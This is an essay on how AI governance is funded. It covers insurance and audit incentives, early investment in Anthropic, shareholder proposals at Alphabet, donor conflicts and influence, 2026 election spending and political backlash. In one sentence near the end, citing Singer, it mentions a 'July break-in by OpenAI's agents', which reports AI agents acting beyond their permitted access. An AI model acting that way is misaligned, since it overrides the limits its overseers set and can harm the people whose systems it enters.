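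The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company being tested chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, as long as it bears enough of the loss itself.

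Insurers' financial incentive to prevent losses also stops at the policy limit. Munich Re insures AI model errors for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). That is 2,000 times Munich Re's limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit saves the same amount by preventing a $50 million mistake as by preventing a $100 billion disaster, and the smaller mistake is far more likely, so the insurer will spend its testing budget mainly on ordinary errors.

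The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but an insurance executive told the Wall Street Journal (republished in the Hindustan Times) that cover on that scale does not exist. Insurers can also refuse the riskiest customers. Armilla avoids medical diagnostics and mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). A refusal makes people safer only if the customer then changes or withdraws the product, and unless the law requires insurance, the customer can go uninsured instead.

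### Why demand depends on the law

Liability law already creates some demand. Companies worry about who will pay when an AI agent makes a mistake, and more insurers are excluding AI from their standard policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes "absolute" exclusions in some policies and new specialist cover to fill the gap. AIUC's report claims that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from "silent" cover, meaning policies written without AI in mind. Some people in the industry call such warnings a sales campaign. Newsmax reports that the consultancy Deloitte expects worldwide AI insurance premiums to reach at most $4.8 billion a year by 2032. Even that upper figure is small compared with the money going into AI.

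Demand for tests of catastrophic risks depends much more on regulation. Only the developer is likely to pay for them, and it can test its own models unless it is required to use an outside tester. California's SB 53 does not require outside audits, and the White House accord is voluntary.

Even a strict law requiring audits of frontier models might not attract venture capital. If ten frontier developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the whole market would be worth $50 million, and losing one client would cost the auditors a tenth of their income. A venture fund that needs a few enormous successes will prefer a company with thousands of possible customers. Auditing could be a decent small business, but its founders and investors would have to be content with a business of that size.

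### Funds that invest for safety

A safety-minded investor is most likely to pass the additionality test by backing small, unfashionable companies. Halcyon Futures makes both grants and venture investments, usually of up to $5 million. According to Manifund, Halcyon reports 30 organisations and companies launched and $500 million in follow-on funding. In January 2026, its venture arm joined a €3.6 million round for Asymmetric Security, a British security company (Tech.eu, *Investor profile*, 2026).

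The $500 million has two possible explanations. Halcyon may have found good founders whom others had overlooked, and its support may have made later investors confident enough to join. Or it may have chosen founders who would have raised the money anyway. One way to find out would be to follow the applicants that Halcyon nearly backed and see how many raised money without it.

Macroscopic makes such investments too, but Coefficient Giving's could be much larger. The Against Malaria Foundation, which receives the shares, expects Coefficient's investments in AI and biosecurity companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though the value of private shares is uncertain. Because Coefficient does not need the profits, it can back useful companies that will never make much money.

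Besides providing money, socially minded investors can help a company keep to its purpose when it finds a more profitable one, as Brest and Born note. For example, an AI auditor's investors might insist that it get no more than a fifth of its income from any one developer. An ordinary investor would have little reason to ask for that, since the limit would slow the company's growth.

### Early investment in Anthropic

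Some safety-minded donors have invested in the developers themselves. In May 2021, a few months after its founding, Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part.

Supporters of such investments argue that investors who care about safety can influence a developer from the inside. They also argue that if a careful company succeeds commercially, customers and governments will ask its rivals to match its safety practices. Critics reply that another strong developer makes every other company hurry and draws safety researchers into building more capable models. Its investors also profit when it sells more AI.

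It is unclear whether Anthropic could have raised the same money from other investors. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million from ordinary investors in September 2021, and Inflection, another AI startup, raised $225 million the next year. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, and could probably have found other backers before long. But most of Anthropic's second round, $580 million in April 2022, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. Big technology companies and ordinary venture funds did not invest large sums in Anthropic until 2023, after ChatGPT made AI fashionable. Without investors connected to effective altruism, Anthropic might have grown more slowly or given its backers more control.

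Tallinn and Moskovitz share responsibility for both Anthropic's good example and the race if their money was essential, but they deserve little credit or blame if others would have supplied the same money on the same terms. A supporter cannot consistently credit them with creating a careful company and also claim that it would have joined the race without them.

There is little public evidence that the early investors influenced Anthropic's main decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, of what is now Coefficient Giving, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, but it is hard to name a decision that he changed. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company, and gave it the power to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust was meant to protect the company's mission from pressure for profit, but it also limits the influence of safety-minded shareholders.

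There is better evidence that a safety-focused company can influence its competitors by example. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed a race by a few months at most. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The British government had also asked developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

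Anthropic has also added to the competition. In March 2024 it announced that its Claude 3 model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on many common tests, which disappointed supporters who had expected it to stay behind the leaders. Nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without it, but a company with nearly $900 billion of computing contracts must be part of the reason they are moving quickly.

According to the Observer, Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife, said in 2026 that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to deploy it safely. If that is true even of a developer whose founders and early investors are unusually careful, owning a stake in such a company is a poor substitute for regulation.

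Buying Anthropic's shares today fails the additionality test, because the money goes to another shareholder. Investing in a new developer that promised to be more careful than Anthropic would be harder to judge, because early funding might make a difference, whether good or bad.

### Funds that own the whole market

Many pension and index funds own shares in AI companies because they own shares in nearly every large company. Such a fund, known as a universal owner, can protect itself against one company's failure but not against a disaster that damages the whole economy. If one of its companies profits by putting the others at risk, any resulting damage lowers the value of the fund's other shares.

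Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion and a fund owns 1% of each. One of them, an AI company worth $2 trillion, could raise its value by 10% by skipping safety tests, but this would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of every other company. The fund would gain $2 billion on its AI shares and lose an expected $4.9 billion on the rest. A founder with 1% of the AI company and no other investments would gain the same $2 billion without the expected loss. The fund should therefore insist on the tests if skipping them would add more than about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

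The same reasoning can favour speed. If skipping the tests also brought forward products that raised the value of all other companies by 1%, the fund would gain another $9.8 billion and would want the AI company to hurry. Universal owners also free-ride on each other, like the billionaires who would each gain if the others paid for AI safety.

Some large funds have published what they expect of companies on AI. In 2023, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, said that boards should take responsibility for AI and that companies should manage the risks and explain how they use it. Legal & General's investment arm in Britain has asked for similar things. These expectations suit any company that uses AI, but the funds do not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop.

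### How shareholders voted

Shareholders can also propose resolutions for a company's annual meeting. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The most popular proposal in 2026, with 18.4% support, was for Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) reports 2.4% support for an AI proposal at IBM.

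Founders' special shares are part of the explanation. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, shares with ten votes each make up 6.9% of all shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the voting results without these shares, assuming their holders all voted with the board.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimate without the ten-vote shares |
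|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Formal AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

All of these proposals would still have lost. None was specifically about catastrophic risk, and the closest, on the audit committee, was among the least popular. Its supporters argued that a written duty would assure shareholders that the board was watching AI's risks, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet replied that it had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as a success for the proposal, but a lawsuit is a more likely cause, because Alphabet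 had agreed earlier in 2025 to create such a committee to settle shareholders' claims over its antitrust record.

American companies can now more easily keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, largely stopped reviewing their reasons for doing so. In 2025 the staff agreed with Amazon on only five of the twelve proposals it wanted to exclude. In 2026 Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

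Shareholders may have more influence than votes suggest. David Wood, in another reply to Brest and Born, argued that even fairly small investors have influenced companies by talking to them. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Dimson, Karakaş and Li, supports this. It studied 2,152 requests that one large investor made to American companies between 1999 and 2009, about 18% of which succeeded. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats because the biggest index funds voted with it, but Exxon continued to expand its oil production.

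Such a campaign might work at Amazon or Microsoft, where each share has one vote. It could not succeed at Alphabet or Meta unless the founders agreed. A donor could pay for the campaign's research and lawyers and buy only a few shares, because the votes would have to come from the large funds.

### What can earn a return

A governance service can earn a profit if someone gains enough from it to pay and cannot get it free.

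| Work | Who might pay | Can it earn a return? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a company's own agents | The company | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | Developers | Yes |
| Insurance against ordinary mistakes | Companies that sell or use AI | Yes |
| Audits of frontier models | Developers, if a law requires audits | Yes, but the payer may influence the result |
| Equipment to verify an agreement | Governments, once there is an agreement | Only with a promised buyer |
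| Drafting treaties and arranging unofficial talks | Donors and governments | No |
| Campaigning for safety laws | Donors | No |

Treaty work has no paying customer because a treaty protects countries whether or not they helped to prepare it. A consultancy could charge foreign ministries for advice, but the poorest ministries, which need it most, could not afford it. Verification equipment is more promising because governments would buy sensors and seals to check compliance with a treaty, but companies will not develop them for a treaty that may never exist. Donors could promise in advance to buy a device that passes agreed tests. Governments and the Gates Foundation did this for pneumococcal vaccines, pledging $1.5 billion so that manufacturers would supply poor countries.

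Independent oversight is difficult for a different reason. Developers can afford to pay auditors, but an auditor that needs their business has an incentive to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

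AI auditors could earn a fair profit under the same arrangement, with a regulator choosing them and developers paying into the fund. But Gujarat already required the audits, and its regulator could punish a factory that failed one. Donors could pay to design such a system for AI and train the auditors, but only a government could make developers join.

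## Whose interests the money serves

A charity that monitors AI companies can have a conflict of interest if its donors own shares in those companies, much like an auditor paid by the company it audits. Critics also worry that a few donors may have too much influence over what officials hear about AI, and that even donors with nothing to gain may have no right to that influence, because nobody elected them. These problems need different remedies, since a billionaire who sells every AI share no longer has a conflict of interest but still has as much influence.

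### Conflicts of interest

The argument has three premises:

1. Laws and agreements on AI change what AI companies are worth.
2. Some of the people who pay for work on those laws and agreements own parts of the companies.
3. People judge a policy less reliably when they stand to gain or lose from it, even if they are honest.

Funders with AI shares may therefore choose grants that suit the companies, and outsiders can't tell whether they have done so.

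Critics disagree about whether funders' financial interests bias them against AI regulation or toward it. A shareholder in Anthropic might avoid funding a campaign to pause AI. But strict rules could help Anthropic, because a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups.

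Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a similar charge, which the outlet had not verified. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and that METR's reviews are suspiciously favorable. METR says it takes no money from AI developers, though they let it use their models for free. Bass identified a possible motive for METR to soften its reviews, but the motive doesn't show that it did.

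Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they wanted any large profit to go to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer get richer from the shares, but they still have a reason to hope Anthropic does well, because any gains would give them more to donate. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A law that cut that valuation by 10% could have cost the charity about $770 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

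Outsiders also can't easily tell where the shares are held. Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation", while the Associated Press article carried by KSL places them in an undisclosed nonprofit. The latest tax filing from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists its private investments as a group and does not name Anthropic.

Coefficient's rule of October 2026 goes further, because it moves shares out of the couple's charities altogether. By default, the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and has no role in AI policy. According to Manifund, the rule covers companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, so it may not apply to the Anthropic stake, which began as Moskovitz's own investment.

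The rule also leaves a less obvious financial interest in the shares. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a cash grant of $212 million to the same malaria charity. If it planned to give another $200 million and the donated shares then rose in value by $50 million, it could give $50 million less in cash and gain as much as if it had kept the shares. It could prevent this by setting its cash grants without regard to the value of the shares.

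The Astralis Foundation instead refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, so it doesn't depend on people whose salaries come from a developer. But a donor who works elsewhere may still own many AI shares. The policy also excludes safety researchers who want much stricter rules than their employers do, and it cuts Astralis off from much of the new money that Anthropic's listing has created.

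Anthropic does not allow its Public Benefit Fund's shares to be used for lobbying or political giving, but the company still spends other money on politics. It also decides who gets the fund's grants. Because the fund is a limited liability company, "transparency is voluntary", as the Cornell researcher Sarah Wolfolds told The New Indian Express. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to The Next Web. A nonprofit may hesitate to criticise the company that pays some of its staff, even if none of the money goes to lobbying.

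Rules about shares don't cover personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported these connections in March 2026 and disclosed that Coefficient is the newsletter's main funder.

### Influence over what officials hear

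The worry about influence would remain even if no donor owned an AI share:

1. Few officials understand advanced AI, so they rely on outside experts.
2. A handful of donors pay many of those experts.
3. Donors tend to choose experts who share their view of what matters.

Officials may therefore mistake the donors' priorities for the independent conclusions of a whole field.

In *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that billionaires in the effective altruism movement were pouring money into Washington. For example, Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Sacks later described a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025).

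The attacks grew in September 2026. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, cites an Axios report that a White House memo called effective altruism globalist and sectarian. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and the technology chief of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, compared the movement to Marxism. Some of these critics have money at stake, but people who distrust the industry make the complaint too. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy lets rich people treat the pursuit of wealth and power as a moral project.

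The thirteen funders in Manifund's digest gave about $570 million in 2025 alone, which lends Sacks's figure some credibility. But much of that money paid for technical research. Coefficient also publishes a database of its grants, which would be unusual for a group hiding a plot, even if the database is incomplete.

One couple provides roughly half the money, which is good evidence that a few donors pay many of the experts. It is less clear that these donors fund only experts who agree with them, since Coefficient has supported the Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel thought an AI catastrophe unlikely if progress is slow. Still, researchers who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to apply for grants to reduce it.

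Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that creating guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Coefficient is dominant for now, but Berger has also said that he does not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant as new donors arrive.

Leading effective altruists also say that their movement has no leader and that its members disagree, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). This is a fair reply to the charge that the movement is a cult, but a weaker one to the worry about influence, since people who disagree may still depend on the same donor and avoid the conclusions that would upset that donor most.

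Fellowships are easier to defend. Scientific societies have paid for experts to work in Congress since the 1970s, and a congressional office can decline a fellow it does not want. Congress also made itself more dependent on outsiders in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. A donor uneasy about paying for officials' advice could support a campaign to reopen the agency.

### Money in the 2026 elections

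People other than donors to AI governance are also trying to influence the rules. Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before the results of two of Leading the Future's races were known.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
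|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63M | At least $54M |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many ran in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of them. Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto, so this is weak evidence about AI spending.

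The AI industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and its allies backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost. NDTV Profit puts their spending at more than $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put it at $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Public First also lost an expensive race, spending $15 million, nearly a quarter of its total, to support Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. But Public First helped Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's AI law, win seats in the House.

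It's hard to say how much this spending mattered. Democrats won control of Congress in a national swing, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes their win partly to voters' anger about data centres. Even a winning candidate may disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

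Leading the Future can also lose many races and still get much of what it wants. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as the group's spokesman pointed out after the election, so its allies have to persuade only 41 senators to block one.

These sums complicate the charge that safety donors have unusual power. Public First outspent its main opponent, but an AI developer helps to fund it, so it is only partly a philanthropic response to the industry. White describes it as one faction of the AI industry's money. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election.

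Public First's $63 million is only about 3% of what the thirteen funders expected to give in 2026. So most of the donors' influence on policy comes from research and training, which voters notice much less than television advertisements.

### Whether donors have the right

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, wrote the best-known recent critique of foundations in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

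1. In a democracy, people should have a roughly equal say in the rules they live under.
2. A rich donor can buy a much larger say by paying for research, training and campaigns.
3. Voters can't remove the donor, competitors can't put a foundation out of business, and taxpayers subsidise its gifts.

A foundation's power therefore needs a justification beyond good intentions. An American in the top tax bracket who gives away $100 million and deducts all of it can save about $35 million in income tax. This subsidy leaves the government with less money for purposes that voters chose.

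Reich also defends foundations because of the same freedom from control. Officials want results before the next election and companies want profits, but a foundation can spend twenty years on an idea that may fail. He argues that paying for such long experiments serves democracy, because the public can then decide through its government whether to adopt the ideas that work.

Tuna similarly told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer of these constraints and can take more risks. Reich, though, considers this freedom acceptable only if the public has the final say.

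Research on cheaper inspections fits his defence well. Companies have little reason to pay for this research, while governments can test whether a method works and are the only ones who can put it into a treaty. The first grants for AI safety in 2015 also fit, since hardly anyone else was paying for such work.

Campaigns for laws fit the idea of an experiment less well, because the donor has already decided what the answer should be. But legislators can vote against the bill, and voters can vote those legislators out. Early support for AI developers is the hardest case. Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI, whose products later changed many people's lives, and the public never got to vote on whether that experiment should continue.

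Short timelines weaken Reich's defence too. A donor who expects advanced AI within five years can't wait twenty years for an experiment's results, and will want governments to act on much weaker evidence.

Public concern about AI is not necessarily support for donors' plans to prevent extinction. Donors might point out that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit said AI would do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But those voters may have been worried about their jobs or electricity bills. The case for public support is even weaker for international agreements, since a pact between the United States and China would affect billions of people who had no vote in either country.

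### Present and future harms

Some people who work on discrimination and labour rights think money for preventing catastrophes takes resources from people AI already harms. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored real exploitation and discrimination.

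The foundations behind the Humanity AI coalition make a milder case. They told the Observer that a handful of companies and their leaders should not make the decisions about AI, and they want workers, artists and teachers to benefit from it. This supports funding work on present concerns, but not necessarily spending less on catastrophic risks.

There is little sign that the two causes compete for the same donors. Most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, so if they stopped funding AI safety, they would probably spend the money on mosquito nets before discrimination lawsuits. Competition for people is more likely. Wolfolds observes that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to match the available funding, and a young researcher who studies biased hiring software may switch to testing for dangerous capabilities because that field has more jobs.

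The evidence on public attention is reassuring. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a short text, so they can't show how legislators divide their limited time between existential risk and immediate harms.

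Government agencies sometimes choose one subject over the other. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers made that choice, and there is no evidence that donors caused it, but it shows that the critics' fear is realistic when one small institution could work on both subjects.

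Catastrophe-focused donors reply that a disaster would also harm the people rights groups defend, and that few others would pay to prevent it. This is a good reason to fund prevention, but it does not show that a regulator with only one inspector should assign that inspector to frontier models.

The 2026 elections suggest that concern about AI's present harms may even help efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. Voters' anger about data centres and jobs helped elect a Congress more willing to regulate AI, and some of its members link the two issues. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, spoke in his victory speech about technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

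### Whether backlash can undo a grant

A grant can make a law less likely if it makes the law look like one party's project. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing, and a donor's campaign would raise that to 12%. If opponents successfully attack the bill as the work of a partisan billionaire, its chance falls to 4%. The campaign then does more harm than good if the attack has more than a one in four chance of succeeding:

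(75% × 12%) + (25% × 4%) = 10%

Opponents can find plenty to attack in the funders' politics and other grants. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors, lists Moskovitz and Tuna as notable supporters of Democratic candidates. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacked Coefficient in February 2026 for criminal justice grants unrelated to AI. Coefficient's spokesperson replied that the grants were meant to improve public safety and that Coefficient stopped making them in 2021. An AI policy group that takes Coefficient's money may still have to defend those grants.

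The government could do more than criticise. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter about reports that Treasury officials were planning to review, and perhaps revoke, the tax-exempt status of left-leaning nonprofits. The letter names the Open Society Foundations, among others, but no AI group. If such a review extended to AI governance groups, a grantee could lose its tax-exempt status, which would harm it much more than defeat on a single bill.

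Hostility to the donors has not so far stopped policy from moving toward what they favor. Within days of the White House memo on effective altruism, Trump agreed to the dialogue with China and signed the accord with AI companies. Some Republicans also support particular safety measures. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First backed, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

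The backlash might also have come without any grants. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire effective altruism, attributes the backlash to events that no donor paid for (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*). They include the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the resignation of an Anthropic employee who feared that AI could kill everyone, and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Singer is defending his own movement, but the timing supports his explanation.

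The clearest example of political money backfiring comes from the other side. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one candidate, Bores, but the campaign mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees. Brockman then cancelled a planned $25 million donation to the group. By late October, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked the industry.

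Nobody has measured how often backlash outweighs the benefit of a governance grant. The danger is probably greatest for campaigns that name candidates and smallest for technical work such as inspection methods. Funding conservative groups might make the cause look less partisan, but it can also raise suspicion. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Humans First, a campaign led by the Trump supporter Amy Kremer, was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

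Some grantees try to avoid such attacks by keeping their funding private, as several policy groups did in the first round of Lightcone Commons. This may protect them for a while, but if a reporter identifies the donor, the secrecy makes the charge of a hidden network easier to believe.
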